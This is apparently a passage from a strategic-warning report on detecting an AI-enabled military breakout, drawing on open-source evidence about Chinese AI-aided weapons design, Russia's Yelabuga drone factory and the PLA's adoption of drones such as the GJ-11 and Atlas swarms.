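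These claims may be publicity, since much of the work looks like ordinary engineering software with a new label. Engineers have used computers to lay out ships for decades, and other Chinese work on the same problems relies on familiar methods. *An optimization method for large-scale cable laying out on ships* describes a program that routes cables with two standard search algorithms, tested on randomly generated layouts. *Research and Application of 2D and 3D Ship Collaborative Cabin Layout Technology* reports that linking flat drawings to three-dimensional models made the layout of an engine room 5 per cent more efficient, a far more typical gain than a factor of 300. State media also have an interest in promoting Chinese technology and the people behind it. In *New stealth fighter jet to play 'crucial role' in nation's defense*, for instance, Zhao (2025) interviewed Wang Yongqing for a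 state newspaper about the J-35A stealth fighter project, which he leads.

Engineers often describe more modest progress than headlines suggest. Gu Yiqing, deputy chief engineer of the shipbuilding subsidiary, said in July 2026 that experts must validate everything the AI produces and that the major shipbuilding countries are all at an early stage. China Daily's *Largest shipbuilder exploring automated design* (2026) quotes her as calling the preparation of design data "fraught with difficulties". Her institute designs merchant ships, and warship designers could be further ahead, but their data are secret and so probably harder to collect and use for training.

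Both readings are probably partly right. Chinese engineers seem to be using AI for parts of their work, but nothing published shows that it has made a whole weapon arrive sooner or perform better. Ordinary modernisation would produce the same papers and interviews, so they hardly change the estimated probability of a breakout.

Generous and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the world as a whole in November 2025. To the best of their knowledge, AI had not led to a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They did not find this very reassuring, because a country that made such a breakthrough would try to keep it secret. They also argued that the American national laboratories were not exploring AI on a large enough scale to know what a rival might find. This argument supports their own proposal for a much larger programme at those laboratories, but it is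 sound within its limits. In Grabo's terms, the absence of a known breakthrough is closer to a lack of information than to a true negative indication.

Later evidence has not changed this assessment. In February 2026, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues judged in an OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, that AI output was not yet changing the foundations of national power. Among the main open questions, they listed when and how AI would speed up militarily significant science. Pruet also co-wrote the earlier paper, so this one does not independently confirm it. In April, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing told Military Times that academics writing in China's open literature frankly acknowledge that the country cannot currently close the overall gap with the United States in military AI (*Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence*,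 2026).

The search for Soviet missiles showed that secrecy can't explain missing evidence indefinitely. A new missile's design could stay hidden on a computer, but its tests would be much harder to hide.

### What to watch at the design institutes

Papers on AI-aided design are now so common in China that an analyst learns almost nothing from another one. Tenders can be more informative. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that the Chinese military's published tenders are strikingly explicit about sensitive capabilities, probably because the military wants bids from commercial companies outside the traditional arms industry. Most of the tenders have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for experiments. A large order for several years' work at one design institute would be much more unusual.

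The most useful tenders may be those for computing. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, China's weapons designers work on networks physically cut off from the internet, so they mostly cannot use language models on sensitive projects until the country builds separate, classified AI systems. Open-weight models make this easier because an institute can run them on its own isolated machines, but it still needs the chips. An order for AI chips by a missile institute would therefore be a more specific sign of AI use in weapons design than the country's total stock of chips.

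Analysts would have to distinguish such orders from the heavy computing that designers already do. The South China Morning Post's *China's naval computer enlists 'internet of cars' for more power* describes a warship simulation that drew on more than 14,000 ordinary processors across China through a platform built for smart vehicles. Analysts would also have to check suppliers' statements about their hardware. An analyst who studied several hundred military tenders in 2025 told Reuters that the military was increasingly using contractors who claimed to rely only on Chinese-made hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips, but Reuters could not confirm this.

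Job advertisements for AI engineers are weak evidence, because almost every large engineering organisation now wants such people. Engineers moving from a frontier laboratory to a weapons institute would be stronger evidence. Analysts could also watch for military researchers who stop publishing. If the people behind the wiring or heat-shield papers stopped publishing but kept their posts, their work might have become useful enough to classify, or it might have failed or lost its funding. Because researchers publish at irregular intervals, an analyst might need a year or more to notice that they had stopped.

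A rise in the number of prototypes would be closer to the thing that matters, but it takes years to establish. Suppose that a country normally shows two new prototypes a year, and that successful conversion would double this to four. If prototypes appear at random around those averages, the probability of seeing exactly k in a year when the average is m is

P(k) = mᵏ e⁻ᵐ / k!

The probability of exactly four is then about 9 per cent at the old pace and 20 per cent at the new one, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. A second year with four prototypes would raise the combined ratio to 4.7, and a third to about 10. By then the analyst would have lost three years of lead time and would know only that the pace had probably doubled. AI might not be the cause. The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026) reports a study by Chinese defence researchers that links a decade of rapid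 weapons development to the way the state mobilises resources nationwide for large projects. That decade produced hypersonic weapons and new stealth fighters, and most of it passed before language models were much use to engineers.

Test ranges offer the best chance of detecting a secret design. Satellites can photograph new launch pads, targets and instruments. Governments usually warn ships and aircraft away from areas where they plan to fire missiles, and these warnings leave a dated public record. But a busy range could mean many new weapons, a large exercise or one missile that keeps failing. A successful test also doesn't indicate how many missiles the country will build, as the V-2 and the SS-6 showed.

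Successful conversion could even reduce activity at a test range, since with better simulation each weapon should need fewer tests. An analyst should therefore count the tests for each new design and measure the time from its first test to its last. Several designs tested in quick succession, each with fewer tests than similar weapons used to need, would be much better evidence of conversion than a busy range.

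## Production retooling: Russia's attack-drone factory at Yelabuga

The factory at Yelabuga, in the Russian republic of Tatarstan, makes the Geran-2, Russia's version of Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone. The drone can carry a warhead of about 50 kilograms more than 1,000 kilometres, and destroys itself on impact. Russia had no factory for such drones when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Three years later it was launching about a thousand a week, including decoys. Outsiders could follow the drone into mass production unusually closely, because satellites photographed the site, somebody leaked the company's documents, and Ukraine counted the drones that arrived. AI had no known part in designing the drone or the plant, so this was not an AI breakout.

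### From an Iranian design to a Russian factory

Russia skipped most of the third stage by buying a finished design. The first Iranian drones reportedly arrived by August 2022. According to *Alabuga's Shahed 136 (Geran 2) Warheads* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024), the company behind the factory agreed in early 2023 to pay Iran $1.75 billion for the means to supply the Russian army with 6,000 drones by September 2025. Iran would send about 600 disassembled drones, then parts for almost 1,350 more, and the Russians would make over 4,000 largely by themselves. These terms come from leaked company papers. The three researchers, who work at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, could not directly confirm that a later batch of papers was genuine, but it was consistent with the earlier leaks and battlefield reports.

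*A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses satellite images to trace the factory's construction. The first two halls, of 38,000 square metres each, belonged to an unrelated project that had begun by March 2021. Their shells were mostly finished in April 2022. In August 2022 workers began paving around them, and trucks brought in equipment. The Russians hung metal netting over the roofs in the summer of 2023 to stop Ukrainian drones, and by September they had finished a security wall. Vehicles and crates around the halls at that point suggested regular production. Two more halls went up next door between March and September 2024. By early 2026 CSIS counted up to 116 buildings in the factory and its associated facilities, with finished housing for roughly 20,000 people.

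Much of the factory's equipment and parts came from abroad. China reportedly supplied machine tools and components, and Russia has used Chinese technology for the drones' engines since late 2023. The Spokesman-Review described a covert payment network that used gold and intermediary countries to get around Western sanctions.

### How early each sign appeared

From January to August 2024 Russia launched about 450 attack drones a month. It launched 1,339 in September and 2,023 in October, according to York's *Russian drone strikes on Ukraine soared to record monthly levels during October* (2024). CSIS's *Drone Saturation* puts the rate at about 1,100 a week by March 2025. Times in the table are counted back from September 2024, when the rise began.

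| Sign | When outsiders could first see or read it | Months before the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Work resumes on the two halls and equipment arrives | August 2022 | 25 |
| Western officials tell the press that Iran will help Russia build drones | November 2022 | 22 |
| Work starts on three large warehouse-type buildings nearby | February 2023 | 19 |
| Netting goes up over the roofs | June 2023 | 15 |
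| The press publishes the leaked plan for 6,000 drones | August 2023 | 13 |
| The security wall is complete and regular production seems to begin | September 2023 | 12 |
| Work starts on two more production halls | March 2024 | 6 |
| Leaked warhead orders become public | By May 2024 | 4 |
| Work starts on two large housing estates | February 2025 | 5 months after |
| Ukraine reports plans to bring in 12,000 North Korean workers | November 2025 | 14 months after |

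The earliest sign meant little by itself, because trucks are an ordinary sight at new halls and, even in 2026, about 85 per cent of the industrial zone's facilities had no known connection with drones. The officials' statements and the leaked plan revealed the halls' purpose, and the satellite images then showed how far the work had progressed. A cautious analyst would therefore probably count the lead time from August 2023, which gives 13 months.

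At least one outside group, the Institute for Science and International Security, correctly and publicly warned in November 2023 that Russia would step up its drone attacks as output grew, according to IranWire's *Progress Reported at Russia's Production Site of Iranian Drones*. Ukraine first struck the site in April 2024, eight months after the plan became public and five months before launches jumped. The strike damaged a dormitory. Students from a local polytechnic worked at the factory, and Iran had trained well over a hundred of them, the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) reported. More than a year after the strike, Ukrainska Pravda's *OSINT Report* (2025) described the attacks on the site as isolated and without serious effect. Although the warning was good, Ukraine had few means of acting on it at a range of over 1,000 kilometres.

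The images also let CSIS measure how long three of the supporting projects took to become operational. They took 16 to 21 months from the start of construction, including nine to twelve months after the exterior was finished. If the production halls took about as long, the two finished in September 2024 came too late to explain the jump in launches that month. Two supporting projects that came into use in April and June 2024, with more combined floor space than the original factory, are a more likely explanation. Albright and Faragasso (2024), in *Imagery Update*, found that more facilities were making drone components that summer.

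NV's *Russia expands Shahed drone plant in Tatarstan, satellite photos show* cautions that images cannot reveal when the production lines inside a new building start running. Analysts instead use indirect clues such as parked cars and tracks in the snow. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed-136 Drone Factory* shows much less snow on the roofs of the two production halls than on surrounding buildings, probably because the halls were heated.

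### How many drones the factory makes

The leaked contract was right about the factory but far too low on its output. It called for 6,000 drones between January 2023 and September 2025, or about 180 a month. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 54,538 launches in 2025 and estimates that 59 per cent were strike drones and the rest decoys. That is nearly 2,700 strike drones a month, fifteen times the contract rate. Other plants made some of these, but probably not enough to account for most of the difference. A contract records what a government wanted when it signed, and Russia came to want many more drones as the war went on. The missile-gap forecasts, by contrast, had been too high.

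Estimates of output also varied widely. Black Country Radio's *Russian suicide drone launches quadruple this year* gives a reported goal of 25,000 drones a year for the plant, while Ukrainian intelligence thought Russia planned to make 79,000 Shahed-type drones in 2025. The estimates may differ partly in what they count. CSIS cites reports that Yelabuga makes more than 5,500 drones a month, which is close to the total launched each month in late 2025 but well above the roughly 3,200 that were strike drones.

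Floor space was a poor guide to drone numbers. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, found that the production area doubled between 2023 and mid-2025, while monthly launches of strike drones rose about sevenfold between early 2024 and June 2025. Launches then levelled off at around 5,300 a month for the rest of 2025, including decoys, even though construction at the factory continued. Anokhin suggests that production had reached its limit or that components were short. He adds that more of the drones carried cameras and radio modems, which need trained operators.

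Launches are an imperfect measure of output because a country can stockpile drones. The analysis website Re: Russia reported that launches rose from about 180 a day to 240 in March and April 2026, but could not tell whether Russia was making more drones or using up its stocks. Zoria (2026), in *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles*, reports a reserve of 6,000 drones that September. That reserve could supply the extra 60 drones a day for 100 days with no increase in production.

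### The software inside the drones

A satellite image of a factory cannot show whether its drones can find their own targets. Most of what outsiders know about AI in Russian drones comes from the wreckage of those Russia has already used.

The V2U is a separate Russian attack drone. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes what Ukrainian military intelligence found inside one: a small Chinese computer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a camera, and only one satellite-navigation receiver. The drone most likely navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the ground, a method Ukrainian jamming cannot disrupt. It also carried a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* also reports a laser rangefinding system, and says that many Western companies use the same Nvidia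 modules in their military products.

These parts could let the V2U recognise and choose a target, but they do not prove that it does so reliably. Vision of Humanity, a website run by a peace research institute, states as fact that V2Us identify targets without a human operator. *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, in Tom's Hardware, reports a Ukrainian general's stronger claim that the MS001, a version of the Shahed with the same module, picks the most valuable target and adapts when the target moves. The record of an earlier Russian drone with Nvidia chips, the Lancet, is a reason for caution. Zak Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told The Cipher Brief in 2024 that the Lancet's autonomy was "generally not great" and perhaps not widespread.

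The leaked papers showed earlier than any wreck that the Yelabuga company wanted drones that could choose targets, which pictures of the factory roof could not have shown. In April 2023 a company delegation visited Iran to buy new types of drone, including 2,130 Seekers, which can select a target in flight. A later list of warhead orders included 2,000 for the Seeker. It is unclear whether the company ever bought these drones in such numbers.

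This gap matters more for a military AI breakout than it did for Ukraine. A hall that makes simple drones looks the same as one that makes drones that can hunt for targets in groups. A rival could also improve weapons already in service by updating their software.

### What to watch in a rival's factories

Floor space appears early, but its purpose is often unclear. By August 2026 analysts had seen large new construction works on about 340 hectares at Yelabuga, and El Español's *Rusia fabrica 3.000 drones Geran-4 y Geran-5 al mes* (2026) reported that nobody outside knew exactly what they were for. A physical link to a known weapons plant is better evidence of purpose, but it comes later. At the two halls begun in March 2024, covered walkways to the factory appeared after seven months, and the security wall was extended around the halls after eleven. New power connections could help distinguish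 a factory from a warehouse, but not a drone factory from one that makes car parts.

**Machine-tool orders** should come before production, since the factory needs the tools first. If the machines suit only a few products, the orders can also indicate what the factory will make more precisely than the building can. Customs records may list the machines, but a buyer can hide its identity by using intermediaries, as Russia has.

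Explosives are harder to pass off as civilian than airframes or electronics, because a civilian drone maker has no use for them. One order in the leaked papers, for 5,000 warheads, required 85 tonnes of HMX, a powerful military explosive, or 17 kilograms per warhead. At the same amount per warhead, Russia would need about 54 tonnes a month to build 3,200 strike drones a month.

Even so, satellite images showed no explosives facilities early enough to give warning. The company had planned a 16,000-square-metre plant to fill warheads, with its buildings spread far apart for safety. Albright and colleagues searched a wide area around the zone and found no such plant as of April 2024. The company had apparently turned to established Russian arms makers instead. An earth-covered bunker of the kind used to store explosives was finished at Yelabuga only in September 2025, a year after launches rose.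 Trade records were more helpful, listing 36 shipments of chemicals for explosives and pyrotechnics to one of the warhead makers between June 2021 and October 2023, nearly all from China. But that firm also supplied other customers, so the chemicals may not all have been for drones.

**Engines and materials** can give a much longer lead time. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked papers from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, about expanding a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan. Báo Mới's *Nga có thể tăng gần 80% sản lượng UAV tự sát Geran* adds that Russia approved the project in May 2026, that a public tender record mentions it, and that satellite images showed workers preparing the ground that summer. The new line should make 500 tonnes a year by 2029. David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, estimates that this is enough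 for 28,000 drone bodies, at about 18 kilograms each. That would be a 78 per cent increase on Ukraine's estimate of 36,000 drones a year. The warning comes up to three years ahead, but the fibre could also go into aircraft or other products, and drones also need engines and warheads.

**Labour** was a late sign at Yelabuga. Construction of the two big housing estates, planned for up to 78 buildings, began after drone launches had multiplied. But it began nine months before Ukraine's report about the North Korean workers, so housing can help predict further expansion. It indicates the expected size of a factory's workforce, but not what the factory will make.

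Long contracts may be the best evidence of intent, because a company has little reason to build for a customer who might stop buying. In Ukrainian News' *Russia significantly expanding its Shahed drone factory in Alabuga* (2025), Albright infers from the building work that the Russian government had committed to buying everything the factory could make. The original contract set a monthly schedule of work and payments, but outsiders know about it only because somebody leaked the contract.

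### Factories that can switch products

A country with flexible civilian factories might start making weapons without constructing new buildings. Andreas Urbanski, who has worked on AI at Google Cloud and on military hardware at Airbus, points out that combat robots and drones use the same batteries, sensors and motors as civilian ones, according to a summary by Vision of Humanity. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, about nine times as many as American factories. Some of China's robotic production lines could presumably switch products with new tooling and software, and satellite photos of the buildings might not show the change.

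Yelabuga gives this objection some support, since its first halls were meant for something else. The change from propeller drones to jets in 2026 supports it further. Ukrainian intelligence estimated in August that Russia was making about 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4s and Geran-5s a month, mainly in the same industrial zone, though nobody has independently verified this. Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* reports about 350 launches of jet drones in June and 1,500 in July. Ukraine's defence minister put the October figure at more than 4,000, according to 24 Kanal's *Более 4 тысяч дронов и 153 ракеты*.

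Russia's long-range drone launches fell from about 6,100 a month in the first half of the year to about 5,300 a month from July to October. But the jet-powered drones were faster and harder to shoot down, and Ukraine began to intercept fewer drones. An analyst who counted only total launches would have wrongly thought the danger was easing.

Censor.NET blames this setback on Ukraine's leaders, who had not anticipated the jet drones. As in Korea in 1950, observers had the information well in advance, but leaders misjudged it. The papers from the 2023 visit to Iran mentioned jet drones, and in May 2024, 25 months before the summer of 2026, the Institute for Science and International Security published a possible order for 677 of them. In 2025 CSIS reported that Russia had started to produce a jet version.

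Flexible factories also make warning harder for some parts of a weapon than for others. A car plant can switch to making drone bodies, but it cannot safely fill warheads. A rival could draw on its explosives stocks for a while, as Russia planned to when it sought the 85 tonnes of HMX from its state reserves. At the late-2025 rate, that would last about a month and a half. To keep producing, the rival would have to expand its explosives industry or import more chemicals, and an observer could look for both.

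### A rival that hides more than Russia did

Russia made little effort to hide the factory, and state media broadcast footage from inside it in July 2025. By then Ukraine knew about the plant and had attacked it, so Russia had little to gain from secrecy. A rival preparing in peacetime would have much more to lose by exposing such a factory.

Without a war, analysts would also lack some of the best evidence, because there would be no launches to count, no wreckage to take apart and no reason for the rival to hang nets over its roofs. Satellites could still see new halls, walls and housing, though a patient government might spread the work among many existing plants. Leaks would still be possible, but analysts could not rely on them.

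Outside analysts now face this difficulty with Chinese missile plants. When they see a new hall, they have to work out whether it is for production, storage or replacing an older building. They can't check an estimate of its output against missiles fired in a war, so the estimate could stay wrong for years.

Spreading production among many plants to hide it, however, means more transport, more suppliers and more people who know about it, and would probably slow the work. Re: Russia notes that both the number of drones and the number of launch sites limit Russia's drone attacks, and that in early 2025 Russia was launching Shaheds from only seven places. A rival with a secret stock of drones would still have to prepare sites and train crews before it could use the drones.

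## Training and deployment: China's unmanned and AI-enabled forces

Drones change the military balance only once units can fly, repair and control them against an enemy who fights back. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have much new unmanned equipment but have not fought a war since 1979. Outsiders can photograph the equipment, but they have little evidence of how well its crews would use it in combat.

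### What a unit needs besides the weapon

Suppose an air force receives 100 attack drones. If its mechanics can keep 70 in working order, it has trained crews for 50, and its radio links can control 40 at once, then it can send out 40 at a time. Buying another 100 drones would not raise that number, but a better radio system could raise it to 50, the most the air force has crews for.

The same limits apply to drone swarms, which are groups of drones coordinated by software. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, describes Atlas, a Chinese swarm system that state television showed in March 2026. One launcher carries 48 drones, and one command system can coordinate 96. An attack with 1,000 drones would therefore need 21 launchers and 11 command systems, however many drones were in storage.

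Units also need a doctrine for using the weapon and practice in fighting alongside other branches. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study, draws partly on interviews with military operators from six places, including Japan, India and Taiwan, who had dealt with the PLA directly. It concludes that the PLA could struggle in wartime to run joint operations and to hit targets it had not planned for. It also describes falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records, which would mislead the PLA's own commanders as well as foreign analysts. The study set out to look for weaknesses, but it acknowledges that the PLA has improved in almost every area.

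Recent assessments of armies based on their weapons have been wrong. RAND (2025) notes that many experts greatly overestimated Russia's ability to overrun Ukraine in 2022. For China, scholars have had to rely on doctrine, training and exercises, and RAND calls the results "mixed at best". *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) argues from similar material that the PLA's reorganisation and exercises show serious preparation, including for an invasion of Taiwan, though an army making such preparations may still be far from ready.

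### The GJ-11 from first flight to operational base

The GJ-11 is a stealthy flying-wing jet drone that carries its bombs internally. Observers can follow its progress from first flight into service through satellite images and Chinese state media. Most of the dates in the table come from The War Zone's *China's Stealth Sharp Sword Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles Deployed To Operational Airbase*. Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* gives the date of the service announcement, and its *PLA's drone family expands as state media details GJ-11's combat capability* gives the date of the first landing on a ship.

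| Date | Event | Years since first flight |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A less stealthy prototype first flies | 0 |
| October 2019 | A mock-up of the redesigned drone appears in a Beijing parade | About 6 |
| May 2024 | Mock-ups stand at a naval site in Shanghai | About 11 |
| By autumn 2024 | The drone flies daily at Malan, a test base in Xinjiang | About 11 |
| August 2025 | Three GJ-11s are at Shigatse, an operational base in Tibet | About 12 |
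| November 2025 | The air force reveals that the drone is in service | About 12 |
| October 2026 | The naval version takes off from and lands on the assault ship *Sichuan* | About 13 |

The GJ-11 took about twelve years to get from first flight to service, and almost six from its first parade to an operational base. But engineers spent part of that time redesigning it, and little more than a year passed between daily test flights and the announcement. In May 2025, satellites photographed a larger drone at Malan. Kadidal's *China's tailless WZ-X UAV conducts flight trials* reports that it has since begun to fly. At the GJ-11's overall pace, it would enter service in the late 2030s, but it could be ready much sooner if its design needs little further work.

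Even the date of entry into service is uncertain. The announcement came with a film of the GJ-11 flying beside crewed jets, and The War Zone's *China's Stealthy GJ-11 'Mysterious Dragon' Soars Out Of The Shadows* cautioned that such a film could not show that units were using the drone in any meaningful way. A year later state television reported that two of the air force's first female drone operators had learned to fly it in five months and had scored a "first-round hit" in its first live strike.

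Știrile ProTV's *Noi imagini cu drona „invizibilă” a Chinei* adds details from the same broadcast that Global Times left out. Thick cloud hid the target, and the drone found it only on another pass. Both accounts can be true, since the drone may have fired its first weapon on the second approach and hit. A commentator on state television took the hit as proof of combat capability, but a drone that hit only half the time would also have an even chance of hitting with its first shot.

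Rzeczpospolita's *Chiny stworzyły drona stealth do niszczenia obrony przeciwlotniczej Tajwanu i Indii* notes that the number of GJ-11s in service and how autonomous they are remain secret, and that a person decided to fire in the test. The case is therefore better evidence of how long an advanced drone takes to reach a unit than of how far the PLA has adopted AI.

### What the 2025 parade showed

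Unmanned weapons dominated the military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets. The display showed which weapons the Chinese government wanted foreigners to notice. Spectators could not tell how many of the weapons existed, whether trained units had them, or how much their software could do on its own.

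The GJ-11 displayed in 2025 was a mock-up, although real ones were at Shigatse that same week. An analyst who took the 2019 mock-up for a weapon in service would have raised the alarm six years early. Dismissing the 2025 mock-up to avoid repeating that mistake would also have been wrong, because the air force announced two months later that the drone had entered service.

Mock-ups can be more informative when they aren't meant for public display. The Sharp Sword mock-ups in Shanghai stood near the shipyard that was building the *Sichuan*, at a site where construction had begun only the previous autumn, according to The War Zone's *Mockups Of China's Sharp Sword Stealth Drone Appear* (2024). They pointed to a naval version of the drone 29 months before one landed on the ship.

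### AI in the PLA's procurement notices

The PLA publishes many of its tenders and contracts, and researchers at CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids from 2023 and 2024. They selected these with keywords and an OpenAI language model, which also translated them, then read a large share by hand. They counted virtual-reality equipment and data labelling as AI-related, so the total is not a count of AI weapons. They found no request for a major weapons system.

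CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from the same two years. They went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one. This pattern is more consistent with an army trying out many products than with one that has chosen a few and is equipping its units with them.

Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, searched six months of procurement notices for DeepSeek's name and found dozens that asked for tools built on its models. Private companies had won most of the contracts. Reuters could not verify all of the tenders (Taipei Times, 2025), but the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* supports the general finding by citing requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek.

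For comparison, an earlier CSET study covered contracts from 2020. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by Datenna, a company that sells such data, covered notices since 2020.

| Study | What it found | Where it looked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2020 contracts | 343 AI-related contracts | More than 66,000 records | 0.5% |
| Datenna | 1,617 tenders with the Chinese words for "smart" or "intelligence" | More than 850,000 records since 2020 | 0.2% |
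| Cheung and Lau | Dozens of documents naming DeepSeek | A platform with about 25,000 notices a day, over six months | About 0.001% |

Each study searched for something different, so the falling shares do not mean that the PLA has lost interest in AI. The totals also differ greatly. At 25,000 notices a day, Datenna's whole collection would equal 34 days of postings. Until researchers agree on what the full set of notices contains, analysts should compare results only within a single study that repeats the same search each year.

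Even a perfect count of these requests would measure only what the PLA wants to buy. CSET's researchers say they could not tell whether the proposals led to working systems or whether units adopted them. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Between 15 and 38 months later, state television showed Atlas coordinating up to 96 drones. No public evidence links that request to Atlas, although the numbers are close.

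The Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power is too slow to fill the gap. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026) notes that the latest edition came out on 23 December 2025 but covers events only to the start of that year. Its coverage therefore ends before the parade, the GJ-11's move to Tibet and the DeepSeek tenders. This edition was also the first to confirm that China had deployed the DF-27, a missile that can reach parts of the United States. American officials presumably knew sooner, but a government that relied on the published report would learn of a new force many months late.

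### How fast the PLA could absorb new weapons

Chinese military writers provide some of the best evidence that absorption is slow. Cheung and Lau cite authors at an army academy who think DeepSeek's R1 is too large for small vehicles in the field. These authors prefer V3 for such uses but warn that it can produce unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The comparison is odd because DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and the two should be about the same size. The academy authors may therefore have had little practice with either. Evaluations from defence research institutes also report varying response times, results that are hard to reproduce over a poor network, and tests too small to support firm conclusions.

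The PLA also wants AI partly to make up for weak officers. According to CSET, the PLA's interest in software that helps commanders make decisions may reflect a lack of trust in its officers' judgement. But an officer who cannot make a good decision alone may also be unable to recognise bad advice from the software.

ISW argues that the PLA's culture makes learning harder. The PLA was investing in swarms long before the war in Ukraine, and the earliest known swarm patent application linked to it is from 2009. Its official newspaper now says the war confirms that swarms are the future, although neither side has used them widely. Officers have little reason to object, since Xi Jinping, China's leader, has purged more than 100 senior officials since 2022, about 60 per cent of them from operational rather than political posts. CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* adds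 that only one of the six generals appointed to the top military commission in 2022 remains, and his career has been in discipline and personnel. The purges might eventually produce a more honest army, but Jones and colleagues find it unclear whether the replacements are better at fighting.

Ukraine shows that an army at war can learn much faster. Both sides have come to rely on cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an on-board camera. Jamming spread in response, designers found ways around it, and any advantage soon faded. Both countries set up separate organisations for unmanned warfare to pass lessons from the front to the people who train and equip new units. Russia built up its force of long-range attack drones, many of them made in Yelabuga, at a similar speed.

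This is strong evidence for cheap, simple weapons and weaker evidence for complicated ones such as AI swarms, which Russia and Ukraine have only tried out. It also concerns armies that learned by losing soldiers. A rival planning a surprise would have to train before the first battle, at closer to a peacetime pace. Once fighting began, its opponents could no longer assume it would learn slowly. ISW acknowledges that the PLA's approach may prove better than the one now common in Ukraine.

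### Signs that units are getting ready

**New units** are the most direct sign that a weapon has moved from testing into service. Outsiders can follow a unit as it forms, as they did with the WZ-7, a large Chinese reconnaissance drone. Bellingcat's *Additional EA-03 Arrive At China's Yishuntun* (2019) counted up to six at an airbase in north-eastern China in January 2019, where observers had reported two the year before. Janes, a defence publisher, matched the serial numbers on two WZ-7s to a particular air division. Neither method would work well for small drones, because a brigade can keep them in crates. ISW suggests watching instead for new FPV companies inside the PLA's existing brigades.

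Construction is an earlier but vaguer sign, as at Yelabuga. Workers at Shigatse had been building at least five hangars and extending the parking area for about a year when the GJ-11s arrived. But the base also houses fighters and several other types of drone, so the work may not have been for the GJ-11s.

Large-scale **operator training** is another of ISW's indicators. If each course lasts five months, as the GJ-11 operators' did, a school with 100 places can train 240 people a year and would need more than four years to train 1,000. Ten such schools could do it in five months, but they would be hard to hide. AI weakens this indicator. Flying a thousand FPV drones at once takes about a thousand pilots, whereas a thousand Atlas drones need only the crews of 11 command systems. A lack of mass training would therefore be reassuring about an FPV force but almost meaningless for a force that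 uses systems like Atlas.

**Changed manuals** are stronger evidence of deployment the more closely they deal with a unit's daily work. A PLA text on strategy called for intelligent unmanned systems in 2020, when most of those now in the news were years from service. A brigade training manual that explained how to use a swarm under jamming, and what to do if the link failed, would suggest that the brigade had a swarm or expected one soon. Armies seldom publish such manuals, so analysts would probably have to infer their contents from military newspapers and journals.

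**Exercises** are easy to see but often scripted, so commanders can rehearse a procedure without finding out whether it would work. The Heritage Foundation (2026) notes that large American exercises are mostly scripted too, and that unscripted contests rarely involve more than a brigade on each side. A large unscripted Chinese exercise, in which an opposing force jammed the drones and could win, would therefore be unusual. If, for illustration, one army in twenty held such an exercise in a normal year, and half of those preparing a breakout did, the indicator would have a likelihood ratio of ten. T2COM (2026), the US Army's training command, reports that the PLA's training centres and opposing forces are becoming more realistic, so the indicator may lose some of its value as such training becomes routine.

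The size of an exercise is a less useful indicator. The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations* found that the PLA's December 2025 exercise around Taiwan was no larger than earlier ones, but it rehearsed seizing the Penghu Islands and parts of eastern Taiwan. An analyst who tracked only the number of ships and aircraft would have missed this change.

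**Weapons moved forward** should in principle be among the last signs before use, but some of China's may already be in place. ISW cites a Reuters report that China has converted more than 200 obsolete J-6 fighters into one-way attack drones. *Satellite Imagery Suggests a New Operational Concept for China's Airpower* (Aita, 2026) uses satellite images to trace the origins of obsolete fighters now parked along the Taiwan Strait. If the converted aircraft stay there for years, their presence cannot warn of an imminent attack, and analysts would have to look for fuel, warheads and ground crews instead.

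### How little time remains

A commercial satellite photographed the GJ-11s at Shigatse on 6 August 2025. The War Zone published the images in October, and the air force announced in November that the drone had entered service. Someone who relied on the press therefore had about one month's notice, out of a possible three or so. An intelligence agency that checked the base every day could have gained most of the other two months, but it would still have had to determine whether the drones were there for a test or a deployment.

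The operators' training gives only slightly more warning time. An observer who needs nine months to detect a sign, assess it and decide would reach a decision four months after the first crews finished training, even if the observer spotted their course on its first day. A force large enough to shift the balance would need many more crews and a good deal of practice together, which could add a year or more, though less if the drones mostly flew themselves.

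The final move could take only days. State television reported that the GJ-11's control cabin fits into a transport aircraft, so its operators can set up at another base without building anything there. Once the move began, a defender could still disperse its aircraft or put air defence crews on alert, but it would be too late to order new interceptors or train people to use them.

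## Which stage gives the earliest reliable signal

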